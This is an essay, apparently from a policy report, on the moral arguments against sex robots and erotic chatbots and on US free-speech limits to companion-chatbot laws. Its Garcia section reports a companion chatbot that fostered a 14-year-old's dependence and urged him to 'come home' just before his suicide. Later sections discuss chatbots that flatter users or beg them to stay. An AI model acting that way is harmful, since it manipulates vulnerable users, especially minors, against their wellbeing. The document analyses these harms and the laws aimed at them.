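Several critics of sex robots believed they were making separate objections, but Danaher found that their arguments had the same structure. The robots represent bad sexual norms, this will have bad consequences, and so somebody should probably do something. He had earlier defended a version that does not depend on consequences. The two can be combined:

1. The simulation represents something wrongful, such as rape or the sexual abuse of a child.
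2. People who make or enjoy it express approval of what it represents, or at least indifference to it.
3. Expressing this is wrong in itself, or it has bad effects.
4. The state therefore has a reason to restrict the simulation.

The fourth step needs more support than the first three provide. Danaher calls the jump to action "something of a non sequitur". Anyone who relies on bad effects needs evidence of them. Someone who thinks the expression is wrong in itself also needs some form of legal moralism, which Devlin defended and Hart rejected.

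### What does the simulation represent?

Danaher borrows an account of symbols from the philosopher Andrew Sneddon. A symbol requires an object, someone who interprets it, and a ground for the interpretation, such as a resemblance. Nobody has to intend a message, so a manufacturer cannot escape the argument by saying it intended none. On this account, symbols matter because they shape how people relate to one another. A racial slur is bad partly because of the relationship it expresses between the speaker and the people it names.

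Sparrow (2017), in *Robots, rape, and representation*, argues that the community, not the person performing an act, decides what the act represents. Some men may desire a woman-shaped robot because it is a robot, but Sparrow says that sex with it will still represent sex with a woman as long as these men are a small minority. His main example is a robot that says no, struggles and accuses its user of rape. Nobody can rape a machine, so he concludes that these responses can only refer to the rape of a woman.

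That is convincing for such an extreme design, but critics also object to ordinary sex robots. Sinziana Gutiu, whom Danaher discusses at length, argues that a robot that always consents represents women as passive and removes any need for communication or compromise. Kathleen Richardson, who campaigns against sex robots, thinks designers have modelled them on prostitution, in which only the buyer's wishes count, not the seller's feelings. Her article *Sex Robot Matters* (Technology and Society, 2017) begins with slavery, the controlled use of one human being by another. Caon's *Property, Personhood, and the End of Love* reviews Richardson's later book, which treats the robots as an extension of property relations that turn people into commodities.

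Richardson's argument cannot depend on ownership alone, because people buy statues of women without implying that women are for sale. It must also depend on sexual use. But if any sexual use of a human-shaped object represents prostitution, then so does a widower's use of a doll that resembles his late wife. In *Should we campaign against sex robots?*, Danaher, Earp and Sandberg reply that a general campaign against sex robots would require a highly conservative view of sexual ethics, which the campaigners would probably reject.

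The philosopher Neil Levy made a related argument in *Virtual child pornography* (2002), after the US Supreme Court struck down the ban on virtual images. He found the evidence that such images harm children inconclusive, but argued that child pornography, real or virtual, necessarily eroticises inequality and so, in a sexist society, contributes to the subordination of women. This explains why a picture might be objectionable even if it has no victim, but the step from children to women is odd. Most people would object to these pictures because of the attitude they express towards children, and would still object if women had complete equality.

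Meanings can also change. Danaher takes several examples from the philosophers Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski. Many Westerners would think it insulting for a husband to pay his wife after sex, but among the Merina of Madagascar it is a sign of respect. The Fore of Papua New Guinea honoured their dead by eating them, which spread a fatal brain disease, so they had good reason to find another way to show respect. Danaher concludes that if sex robots turned out to do good, people would have a reason to change the meaning they attach to the robots.

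This reply barely helps a user who wants to choose a meaning for himself today. The philosopher Stephanie Patridge argues that some images have an "incorrigible social meaning", which nobody can reasonably deny given their society's history. A cartoon that depicts a black person as an ape is racist even if the person laughing at it says he only likes the drawing.

### Does enjoyment imply approval?

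A novelist can describe a murder without approving of it. *Lolita* is narrated by a man who sexually abuses a girl, and Nabokov lets the reader see through his excuses. If depicting a wrong were enough to condemn a work, novels like *Lolita* would be condemned too, so the argument's second premise has to distinguish depiction from endorsement.

In *Robotic Rape and Robotic Child Sexual Abuse*, first published in 2014, Danaher tried to show that some users do cross that line. He made a tentative case for extending criminal law to robots that imitate rape victims or children, even if using them affects nobody else. His main example was *RapeLay*, a 2006 Japanese video game that rewards the player for stalking and raping a mother and her two daughters. Following Patridge, Danaher argued that someone who enjoys this either wants the real thing or is insensitive to what rape means in their society.

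Danaher thought the inference was stronger for robots, because a player acts through a figure on a screen while a robot's user acts with his own body. He also cited an experiment in which people found it very difficult to smash a fake baby's head against a table, even though they knew it was not real. In his view, anyone who enjoys simulated abuse must either lack this resistance or have suppressed it.

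The experiment supports a weaker conclusion than that. Medical students learn to overcome a strong reluctance to cut up corpses, and nobody thinks worse of them for it. The objection to the user is that he enjoys the abuse, and the experiment did not study enjoyment.

Sparrow bases his objection on virtue ethics, which judges people by their settled dispositions, including what they think and desire. On this view, a man who regularly enjoys raping a robot shows himself to be sexist and cruel, whether or not he would ever touch a woman against her will. But Sparrow admits that this raises a puzzle, because he does not believe that patting a robot dog makes anyone kind. If cruelty to a chatbot reflects badly on a user, it is not obvious why months of tenderness would not reflect well on them.

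Moen and Sterri also defend the character of some users, arguing that a paedophile who turns to an object to avoid harming a child is showing concern for children. Danaher answers that the argument applies to only some users, that it depends on whether the object makes abuse less likely, and that a lesser wrong is still not good. Beating someone up is better than killing them, he points out, but both show bad character. But a beating has a victim, so he is assuming what he needs to prove.

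Danaher's simplest case rests on the law of attempts rather than on symbolism. English courts can convict someone of attempting an impossible crime, as in *R v Shivpuri* (1986), where a man thought he was dealing in illegal drugs but had only harmless vegetable matter. Someone who tried to abuse a robot, believing it was a real child, could similarly be guilty of an attempt. That mistake is far-fetched with robots but not in online chat. Danaher mentions "Sweetie", a computer-generated ten-year-old girl that the Dutch branch of the charity Terre des Hommes used to catch men seeking to abuse children online. A man who tries to abuse Sweetie because he believes she is real has shown that he is willing to abuse a real child.

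### Why does virtual murder seem acceptable?

Millions of people kill characters in video games, and few of them would tolerate a game about abusing children. In *The gamer's dilemma*, Luck (2009) asks what justifies the difference, since neither game harms a real person. If nothing justifies it, either both are acceptable or both are wrong.

The obvious answer is that the second game reveals something worse about the player. According to Danaher, Luck replies that some people may enjoy virtual murder because they are attracted to killing, while others may enjoy either game for a different reason, such as its power to shock. Philosophers have proposed other ways out:

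- Christopher Bartel, as IEET's *The Gamer's Dilemma* explains, argues that virtual child abuse is itself child pornography, whereas virtual murder is not an instance of anything comparable.
- Patridge relies on history. Sexual violence has helped to keep women subordinate, and a typical shooting game has no such background. A game about lynching would.
- Tillson, in *Is It Distinctively Wrong to Simulate Doing Wrong?*, accepts that virtual murder is wrong too.
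- *Resisting the Gamer's Dilemma* attributes the difference to conventions of taste, not morality.
- *How to (dis)solve the Gamer’s Dilemma* (2020) shifts attention from what a simulation shows to whether the experience feels real to the person having it.

Bartel's answer mostly raises another question, which is why child pornography is wrong when it shows no real child. Patridge's answer comes closer, but it needs to account for what the player enjoys. In most shooting games, players enjoy aiming, competing and winning, and few would quit if the designers replaced the soldiers with aliens. In a sexual simulation, the user is aroused by the act it represents. A player who enjoyed only the victims' suffering would be much harder to distinguish from the user of a rape simulation, which suggests that Luck is right about such a player.

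The difference in enjoyment also explains why the argument applies to fewer novels and films than its critics fear. It applies to pornographic stories that present rape as something to enjoy, including ones that many adults read without harming anyone, but not to other works merely because they contain a rape. Sparrow accepts that his argument about behaviour would also apply to these pornographic stories. People who find that conclusion unacceptable have a reason to reject the argument when it is applied to chatbots too, because an erotic role-play is much like a story that the reader helps to write.

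### Is it wrong in itself, or because of its effects?

Under two theories, the criminal law could act without evidence of harm to others. The philosopher Steven Wall thinks the state may protect people's moral character because self-respect is part of a good life. Antony Duff, a theorist of criminal law, would punish only "public wrongs", which a community ought to condemn collectively. He counts hate speech and extreme pornography among them. Danaher used both theories without fully endorsing either.

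Wall's theory would justify a great deal of interference, because people damage their characters in many legal ways, such as gloating over others' misfortunes. Duff's theory fits a product on public sale better than a private conversation. Sparrow also thinks that designing a rape robot expresses contempt for women far more than using one does, because designing one takes a team of engineers, funding and long, deliberate work. By the same reasoning, a company that promotes a character with the slogan "she never says no" is more open to criticism than the subscriber who talks to her.

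Punishing users would also require watching them. Danaher suggested in 2014 that internet-connected robots might make surveillance practical and that people were becoming more tolerant of it, though he preferred to target manufacturers and suppliers. Operators already store chatbot conversations, so the police could search for forbidden fantasies without entering anyone's home. That makes a law against users easier to enforce but much more intrusive.

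By 2017 Danaher still thought that many sex robots would have troubling meanings, but now argued that they should be judged by their effects. He compared the question to research on pornography, where thousands of studies have not produced agreement. Some find that users are slightly more accepting of sexual aggression, others that they have more progressive attitudes towards women, and still others suggest that aggressive men simply watch more of it. Surveys of doll owners have also been inconclusive.

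Sparrow finds it plausible that simulated rape makes real rape more likely. He draws an analogy with advertising, where companies spend billions linking their products with pleasure and presumably get results. But a soft-drink advertisement encourages people to do something legal, cheap and socially accepted. Its success is weak evidence that a pleasant association can overcome a person's conscience and fear of prison. Sparrow accepts that many people will find the argument unconvincing.

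The argument about women's equality needs evidence too. The philosopher Anne Eaton says pornography is especially effective at shaping attitudes because it makes subordination sexually exciting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Sex Markets* notes that she limits this claim to pornography that eroticises inequality and accepts that her causal account needs empirical support.

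Danaher argued in a 2014 article that ambiguous evidence might strengthen the case for a ban on rape robots, because existing attitudes to consent are so poor that the law should not risk making them worse. But without knowing whether the robots affect those attitudes, we can't know whether a ban would improve them. His better proposal, from 2017, is to treat the arrival of sex robots as a social experiment, with small releases, monitoring and a way to stop. Chatbot operators could run such an experiment cheaply. They could randomly assign adult volunteers a character that always agrees or one that sometimes declines, then measure their attitudes to consent months later, much as the British trial varied a chatbot's warmth.

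### Two erotic chatbots

Two chatbots might both play adult women for adult users. The first accepts every sexual request. The second plays a submissive partner because the user asked for that role.

Any single conversation with the first chatbot shows two adults agreeing to have sex, which is not wrongful. Any problem appears only over months, as the character is never tired, busy or uninterested. Sparrow notes that a pornographic film represents a woman as always available only while someone is watching it, whereas a robot that can never refuse does so for as long as it exists. A companion with a persistent persona is more like the robot.

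The user could answer that software generally does what people ask, and nobody thinks a program insults travel agents by booking every hotel its user wants. But being able to refuse sex matters far more than being able to refuse a booking, so the first premise has some force. The second premise is much weaker, because a man can enjoy imagining a willing partner and still believe that women may refuse him. Most private fantasies probably do not include a partner who stops to give explicit consent.

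The second chatbot is easier to defend, though it looks worse at first. Couples who play at dominance and submission commonly agree on limits beforehand and choose a word that stops the scene. If the character does the same, the conversation represents two people consenting to an unequal game. Someone making an argument like Levy's would still object that the inequality is what makes the game exciting, but the same objection would apply to the couples. The argument is even weaker if a woman asks a male character to obey her, or if both parties are men. In his article on robotic rape, Danaher set aside robots that would let a user play the victim, because he did not think they raised an issue for the criminal law.

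Sparrow's main objection applies to the second chatbot if the character withdraws consent and the user carries on for pleasure. A stop word protects only the user, since the software cannot be hurt. But it changes what the scene represents, because ignoring it would turn an agreed game into a simulated rape.

Danaher's point about physical distance gives a mixed result for both chatbots. The user touches nothing, as in a video game, but he usually writes as himself, not as an invented character. His messages may therefore reveal more about him than playing a video game would, though less than using a robot would.

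### Would it help if the chatbot could refuse?

For adult characters, a simulated "yes" or "no" changes the meaning of the scene even though nobody is consenting. Danaher suggests that a sex robot could be programmed to refuse at random some of the time and otherwise to signal consent clearly. In his earlier article, he raised the possibility of a law preventing a robot from being used for sex until it had given such a signal.

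Sparrow thinks this leads to a dilemma. If a robot can refuse, some users will predictably ignore the refusal, and its makers will have built something people can use to simulate rape. If it can't refuse, it represents a woman who is always available. He concludes that there may be no ethical way to design a sex robot modelled on a woman.

A chatbot can avoid part of this dilemma. A robot's body is still there after it says no, as in the scene from *Humans*, but a chatbot can stop writing its side of the scene, so the user cannot continue it with that character. The refusal then takes effect without a struggle for anyone to enjoy. Other features of the product can undermine this, however. Many chatbots let users regenerate an answer they dislike, and a user who does so until the character agrees is simulating something close to wearing a person down.

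Random refusals might also teach the user persistence instead of respect, a drawback the philosophers did not have in mind. Unpredictable rewards, which an early version of SB 243 would have barred, can keep people trying. An operator could make this worse by selling an upgrade that removes the refusals, which would bring the product much closer to the purchased consent Richardson objects to. It would be better for the character to refuse for a reason the user can understand, such as an insult or a limit they had agreed on, and to hold to that refusal.

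Sparrow's other suggestion is to make the robot look so much like a machine that sex with it represents sex with a machine. For a chatbot, that would mean a character that openly presents itself as software and has no human biography. A notice above the chat would not be enough if the character is a 24-year-old nurse called Emma. Few customers may want a companion that presents itself as software, but an operator that offered one would avoid most of the objections about women.

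Simulated consent makes no difference if the character is a child. Danaher's 2019 article quotes the philosopher Litska Strikwerda, who argues that the law and morality treat sex between an adult and a child as always imposed, so a simulation of it also represents an imposed act. A simulation in which the child character agrees to everything is therefore no better than one in which the character resists. The symbolic argument is most convincing here, because the wrong in its first premise does not depend on how the character responds.

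### Laws that make a statement

Some existing laws rest partly on symbolic grounds. Examples in *How Should we Regulate Child Sex Robots* (Danaher, 2020) include the bans on desecrating corpses and England's offences of possessing extreme pornography or drawn sexual images of children. The bans on desecrating corpses are not purely symbolic, because desecration usually distresses relatives and the dead person may have cared what happened to their body. Danaher still uses these laws to support restricting childlike robots, but he calls the resulting case "quite a weak one".

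Some US legislators want to define the legal status of AI itself. Ohio's House Bill 469, which Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced on 23 September 2025, would declare AI systems nonsentient for all legal purposes. According to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission, no AI could be a person, or the spouse or domestic partner of a human or another AI. Claggett says the law must draw a clear line between people and programs, Fox News reports.

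The bill had two committee hearings in autumn 2025 (FastDemocracy, *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood*, 2025) and was still in a House committee the following spring. In November, Trau reported that legislators were unlikely to pass any substantial AI rules before their December deadline (*Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*, 2026). The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the session ends.

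| State | Proposal | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio | HB 469: no personhood or marriage for AI | In committee in spring 2026; unlikely to pass before the session ends |
| Missouri | HB 1462 (2025) and HB 1769 (2026): much the same terms | The sponsor introduced the second bill after the first failed to become law |
| Kentucky | AI is not a person and cannot shield anyone from criminal liability | A legislator announced the proposal in September 2026 |
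| Utah | HB 249 (2024): government bodies may not recognise AI as a legal person | In force |

The ban on marriage is almost entirely symbolic, since Ohio already does not let anyone marry software. A man could still hold a ceremony and call his companion his wife, but the state would not recognise the marriage. Meeker (2025), in *Fiscal Note & Local Impact Statement*, found that the bill would have no direct effect on public finances. The rules on personhood are more practical, since they are meant to stop companies and users from blaming a machine for what they did with it. The title of the Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769*, the "AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act", clearly reflects this purpose, and James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, describes the same aim in Kentucky.

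A state that refuses to recognise a marriage to a chatbot expresses a view about such relationships without stopping anyone from having one. This needs much less justification than a ban on erotic role-play, which would prohibit the conversation itself. Ohio's declaration that AI is nonsentient for all legal purposes would not justify such a ban. Under the declaration, a chatbot could not legally be the victim of abuse that a user simulates with it, so a legislator who wanted to forbid the simulation would have to give another reason why it is wrong.

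## How far does free speech limit companion-AI laws?

An American court may strike down a restriction on companion chatbots even if legislators had a good reason for it, because nearly everything these products do consists of words. If the First Amendment protects those words, a law aimed at their content normally faces strict scrutiny; otherwise it faces only the lenient rational-basis test. No appeals court has settled whether the First Amendment protects them, and the best-known trial judge to consider the question declined to answer it.

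### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Megan Garcia, Sewell Setzer's mother, sued Character.AI's developer, its two founders and Google in October 2024. In the main ruling in the case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida took her allegations as true, as judges must when a defendant asks them to dismiss a suit before trial.

Sewell downloaded the app in April 2023, when he was 14. App stores then rated it suitable for ages 12 and up. He talked mostly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*, and one of them, Daenerys Targaryen, asked him to stay faithful to it. He left the school basketball team and wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without the character. His therapist, who did not know about the app, blamed social media. In February 2024 he asked the character what it would say if he could come home right now.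 It urged him to come, and he killed himself moments later.

Garcia's claims included defective design, failure to warn, negligence, deceptive trade practices and wrongful death. The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred every claim. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but let most of the case continue.

Conway first ruled partly in Character.AI's favour. She wrote that a chatbot has no rights of its own because it isn't a person, but that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. The Supreme Court had let a beer seller assert the rights of young men whom Oklahoma barred from buying beer, and she thought Character.AI was in a similar position.

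She then asked whether the output users received was speech at all. The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects, but in her view it had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". She was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that they were, so the company could raise the argument again later with better evidence.

Conway also allowed the product-liability claims so far as they concerned the app's design and not the ideas it expressed. Her examples of design included missing age checks and characters programmed with human mannerisms. But one of those mannerisms was typing "Uhm", which is also part of what the character says. A message like "I missed you" could therefore count as either design or expression.

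The question never reached trial. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the judge dismissed the case in January 2026 after the parties agreed to settle, and gave them 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the suit. The companies also agreed in principle to settle several similar cases, according to Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026).

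### Is a chatbot's output speech?

Conway relied on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurring opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large social media platforms could remove or demote users' posts. The Supreme Court sent the challenges to both laws back to the lower courts but explained that selecting and arranging other people's speech is itself expressive. Barrett wondered whether this would still be true if a platform's owners left the selection to an AI tool, since perhaps no human would then have made an expressive choice.

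Her question is a good one about the platform's rights as a speaker, but it does not answer an argument based on readers' rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive Communist propaganda from abroad without asking whether the foreign authors had First Amendment rights. Corbin Barthold, a lawyer for the technology trade association NetChoice, made a similar argument at a September panel on Capitol Hill. He said that Aristotle has no First Amendment rights, but Americans have a right to read him (transcript in NetCaucus, 2026).

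The obvious reply is that Aristotle, unlike a chatbot, meant what he wrote. Matthew Bergman, whose law centre represents families suing technology companies, says in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* that chatbot output is not meant to communicate anyone's thoughts. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, answers that a state could then forbid chatbots to express viewpoints it disliked.

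Branum has the better argument. If chatbot output had no protection, a governor could ban chatbots from criticising the governor, provided a court could find some rational purpose for the ban. Few judges would accept that, whether or not they thought machines could mean what they say. The user also writes part of every conversation, and *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) argues that denying protection would ignore this human contribution.

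Operators can also claim rights as editors. Barthold argued that companies make expressive choices when they decide whether a model has a sense of humour and how strongly it contradicts its user. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, told the same panel that some of developers' choices are expressive but many are not. *Moody* does not rule out her view, because the majority expressly did not consider feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. A federal court in San Jose may have gone further in August 2026. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), which is scathing about the decision, summarises it as protecting a platform's choice to block speech but not its choice to recommend it. On that approach, a company could hardly claim that a character was its own expression if software had automatically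 tuned it to keep people talking.

Relying on editorial control is also risky for an operator. To show that it speaks through its chatbot, the operator has to point to decisions by its staff, such as an instruction that the character should express longing whenever a user leaves. A plaintiff could use that instruction to prove that the company meant to make users attached. This risk may be one reason to stress users' rights, as the *Garcia* defendants did. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, remarks that if the defendants were not claiming to be the publishers, it is unclear what their own First Amendment role was.

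Other cases have not resolved the dispute. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, decided the same month as *Garcia*, the Georgia judge required the radio host to prove actual malice, which means OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. *The Listener's First Amendment* points out that this is a First Amendment rule, so the judge was treating ChatGPT's output much like a publisher's. OpenAI has also raised a free speech defense in a widow's suit over the Florida State shooting, and Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that she responded that the company cannot hide behind the First Amendment.

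Older software cases suggest that courts might avoid the free speech question. In *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), a federal appeals court refused to protect a program that told customers when to buy and sell currency futures, because its makers marketed it as instructions to follow mechanically. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) finds that courts have disagreed about whether software is speech but have upheld rules on what software does. It still advises policymakers to assume a high level of protection for AI models. That advice is sensible for companions, because regulating what they do means regulating what they say.

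### Notices and warnings

The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people say things. The main exception comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about lawyers' advertisements. A state may require a business to give customers purely factual and uncontroversial information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome. Outside this exception, a law that dictates a message usually faces strict scrutiny.

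Colorado passed a law requiring social media platforms to show users under 18 information about how social media affects young people's brains and health. In *NetChoice v. Weiser*, a federal judge blocked the law in November 2025, finding that it probably compelled speech on a disputed question. The state appealed in December. NetChoice cites the decision in its challenge to a similar Minnesota law (NetChoice, 2026). It has also sued New York, according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*. *No 1st Amend exception for CA* (Bilyk, 2026) reports that California's warning law has been in court since October.

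Most of the statements that chatbot laws require are much plainer than Colorado's.

| Required statement | Where | Is it factual and uncontroversial? |
|---|---|---|
| The user is talking to software | All twelve states | Yes |
| How to reach a crisis service | All twelve states, after signs of suicidal thoughts | Yes |
| Companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors" | California, SB 243 | Doubtful, because it is a judgement about the product |
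| Chatbots cannot feel emotions such as love | North Carolina bill | Probably true today, but philosophers dispute whether machines can have feelings |

Of the warnings in force, California's suitability warning is the most vulnerable to a free speech challenge. The state could point out that the words "may" and "some" make the warning milder than a film rating. If a court still found it controversial, California would have to prove that the warning protects children and that the state could not protect them just as well by publishing the advice itself.

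New York's notices, repeated every three hours, are accurate, but they are meant to weaken users' attachment rather than correct a mistake. Several appeals courts have allowed factual disclosures for purposes other than preventing deception, so that purpose may be enough to justify the notices. But an operator could argue that a reminder in the middle of a story is an undue burden with no proven benefit, since no experiment has tested the notices. The free-speech group FIRE has objected to New York's requirement and to a bill that would have shut down some companions for 24 hours after a user mentioned self-harm.

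A company could also argue that *Zauderer* does not apply, because courts developed the rule for advertising and a conversation that a customer pays for, like a novel, is not an advertisement. But courts have also applied the rule to product labels, and a notice above the chat looks more like a label than like a line inserted into the dialogue.

Adam's Law also compels speech by requiring operators to write a risk assessment before releasing a chatbot. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld an injunction against a comparable duty in California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, a 2022 law on online services that children are likely to use. The judges objected that the duty made companies form opinions about which content might harm children and then act as censors for the state. California can more easily defend the newer duty if the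 assessment focuses on what the operator's product does, such as exposing private data. The part on severe psychological harm is more vulnerable to challenge because a chatbot would cause such harm mainly through what it said.

### Age checks

In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a Texas law that makes websites verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors. The majority reasoned that a state may require proof of age because children have no right to see such material, and that the requirement burdens adults only incidentally. It therefore applied intermediate scrutiny. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, would have applied strict scrutiny because the law made it harder for adults to reach speech that was lawful for them.

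*Paxton* makes age checks for erotic chatbots fairly safe. The state would have to show that the check serves its interest in protecting children without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. It would help to require the check only before sexual conversation and to make companies delete the data afterwards. (The same Texas law also required health warnings about pornography. The Fifth Circuit blocked those as compelled speech, and the Supreme Court did not review that part.)

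Most of what a companion says is affectionate, not sexual, and children have a right to hear much of it. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. The Court held that states may keep sexual material from children but may not create new categories of speech to shield them from. The Court was not persuaded by the psychological research, which showed small correlations and did not prove that the games caused harm.

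New York's Article 48 is therefore the age-check rule most open to a free-speech challenge. It requires adults to prove their age before a chatbot may tell them that it missed them, a statement that is lawful for adults and not obscene for children. If a court followed *Brown*, the state would have to prove that such statements seriously harm minors and that no less restrictive rule, such as acting on signs that the user is a child, would protect them. The trials of companion AI recruited adults, and their results on wellbeing would not meet the standard of proof in *Brown*. New York could reply that a machine that adapts to one child is more dangerous than a finished game. The Court in *Brown* gave little weight to the argument that games are special because they are interactive, but no game in 2011 could talk with a child about the child's own life, such as by asking how an exam had gone.

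Adam's Law resembles the Design Code more closely. The Code required businesses to estimate the ages of child users or give everyone the protections meant for children, and chatbot operators will have nearly the same choice. In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit lifted an injunction against this requirement. NetChoice had challenged the requirement in all its applications at once but had not shown, as *Moody* requires for such a challenge, that the unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh the constitutional ones. A single operator with a detailed account of its own users might still succeed.

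The Ninth Circuit kept other parts of the Code blocked because they were too vague, including a ban on using children's data in ways "materially detrimental" to their wellbeing. Because children differ so much, a company could not tell in advance which uses the ban would cover. Washington's ban on "excessive praise" is open to the same objection because the term is undefined.

### Time limits

A Virginia law that took effect in January 2026 limited users under 16 to one hour a day on each social media platform unless a parent changed the setting. A federal judge blocked it the next month in *NetChoice v. Jones*, which NetChoice (2026) cites in a suit against Nebraska. The judge accepted that Virginia had a compelling interest in protecting children from addictive products. But she thought the limit was both too broad and too narrow, because a child could not finish a long church service on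 a video platform but could watch one of the same length on a streaming service.

Adam's Law similarly limits children by default to one hour per session and two hours a day. This is probably its weakest clause, because the limit applies whatever the child is doing, and the law defines companions broadly enough to include general assistants. A 16-year-old who spends two hours on chemistry homework with ChatGPT could be unable to use it for her French essay that day, even though the chemistry posed none of the dangers that persuaded legislators to act.

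California would have to prove that time spent with companion AI itself causes harm, and that break reminders or optional parental controls would not be enough. The OpenAI and MIT trial would be weak evidence, because it did not assign participants different amounts of time and included only adults. Letting parents lift the limit helps the state only a little. Virginia's law allowed that too, and the Supreme Court in *Brown* rejected the idea that a state may restrict children's speech unless their parents consent.

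A limit on emotional role-play alone would fit the evidence better than a broad limit that also covers homework. But it would single out speech by its content, which would make strict scrutiny harder to avoid. A challenger would therefore have an argument against either limit.

Adam's Law bans push notifications to children, which raises a milder free-speech problem. In Arkansas, NetChoice has asked a court to block a law that bans notifications during certain hours. The ban in Adam's Law applies at every hour, but children can still open the app and read whatever the character says.

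### Claimed feelings, opinions and flattery

States might argue that relationship rules govern a product's behaviour and only incidentally affect its words. *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) makes that argument harder to sustain. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor in Colorado, challenged the state's ban on conversion therapy for minors, which covers attempts to change a patient's sexual orientation or gender identity. Her counselling consisted only of conversation. Colorado argued that it was regulating professional treatment and that any effect on speech was incidental.

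The Supreme Court ruled for Chiles. It held that the law, as applied to her, regulated speech and did so based on viewpoint, because a counsellor could support a young patient's identity but could not help a patient who wanted to change it. Courts treat viewpoint discrimination as the worst kind of content regulation. Justice Kagan agreed, but wrote separately that a law restricting a subject without taking sides would be a harder case.

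After *Chiles*, New York's description of what it forbids as "unsafe features" is unlikely to have much effect on how courts treat the bans. If chatbot output is speech, the clause in any of the chatbot laws most vulnerable to challenge is Article 48's ban on presenting replies as personal opinions, even when the user has asked for one. A teenager who asks whether a chatbot finds a war unjust or a novel dull is seeking the kind of exchange the First Amendment protects most. New York would have to prove that presenting a chatbot's replies as personal opinions seriously harms minors. The state could argue that the clause only forbids chatbots from pretending to be someone with a life and convictions, but it would still have to explain why a notice would not correct that pretence.

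The bans on claimed feelings are easier to defend, though they raise a problem of viewpoint discrimination. California lets a chatbot tell a child that it is not conscious but bars it from saying that it is. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some philosophers consider it deeply uncertain whether AI systems are or could be conscious. An operator could argue that the state has silenced one side of that debate. California's best answer is that it regulates what a seller tells children about its own product. A statement like "I feel lonely without you" can keep a customer paying, and misleading commercial speech has no First Amendment protection.

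To rely on this, California would have to persuade a court that the character's words are commercial and misleading. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), a case about a man who lied about winning a medal, that falsehood alone does not remove protection. A character's claim to feel sad would be difficult to treat as a sales message inside an obvious story, but not next to an upgrade offer.

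Flattery rules have a similar imbalance, since they let a chatbot call an essay terrible but not brilliant. If courts accepted Barthold's view that a chatbot's degree of agreeableness is an expressive choice, all such rules would face strict scrutiny. For these rules, at least, the states have causal evidence from experiments by Cheng and colleagues. But those experiments concerned adults' quarrels, and a court might ask why they justify a ban on praising a child's essay. California's test of disproportionate praise is more likely to be upheld than New York's ban on all flattery because it is narrower.

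Courts should still uphold some relationship rules even if they fully protect chatbot speech. A chatbot that asks a user to buy something to keep the relationship going is making a seller's offer, and truthful commercial speech receives only intermediate scrutiny. A false claim to be a licensed therapist misleads customers about a service. A ban on begging a user to stay is less secure because it targets persuasion, but it covers very little speech, and experiments by De Freitas and colleagues show that such messages delay people who have said they want to leave. A court might accept the ban for minors on those two grounds.

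### No challenge to a chatbot statute so far

As of early December 2026, no company or trade group appears to have challenged a companion-chatbot statute in court. Article 47 and SB 243 mostly require notices and protocols, which are cheap to provide, and the Computer and Communications Industry Association supported SB 243. The laws with the clauses most vulnerable to challenge are not yet in force.

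The nearest case is xAI's challenge to a Minnesota law on AI-altered pictures. The law bans AI "nudification", meaning the generation of realistic intimate body parts that were not in the original image, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the company argued that the ban restricted speech by content and covered too much lawful material. The trial judge refused an injunction, mainly because xAI had waited about three months to sue. The company appealed, and by 2 October a federal appeals court had temporarily blocked the ban, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports.

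A temporary order does not decide whether the law is constitutional. But an AI company got Minnesota's law paused even though the state had a much stronger claim of harm to third parties than any state has for banning flattery. The trial judge also objected to delay, so a company that challenges Washington's or Oregon's law just before it takes effect on 1 January 2027 will have to explain why it has waited since March 2026, when legislators passed both laws.

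### How Europe would weigh the same rules

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to receive and impart information and ideas, so an operator or a user could bring a complaint without first winning an argument about machine authorship. The European Court of Human Rights would then ask whether the government had given relevant and sufficient reasons for the rule and whether the burden was proportionate. It does not need to decide first whether the rule targets content or viewpoint. The court gives governments more latitude over commercial expression and morals than over political debate.

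California's two-hour limit for children would probably fare better under this approach, since parents can lift it and it is meant to protect children. New York's ban on opinions would still be vulnerable to challenge, particularly where it applies to adults, because less restrictive measures are easy to think of.

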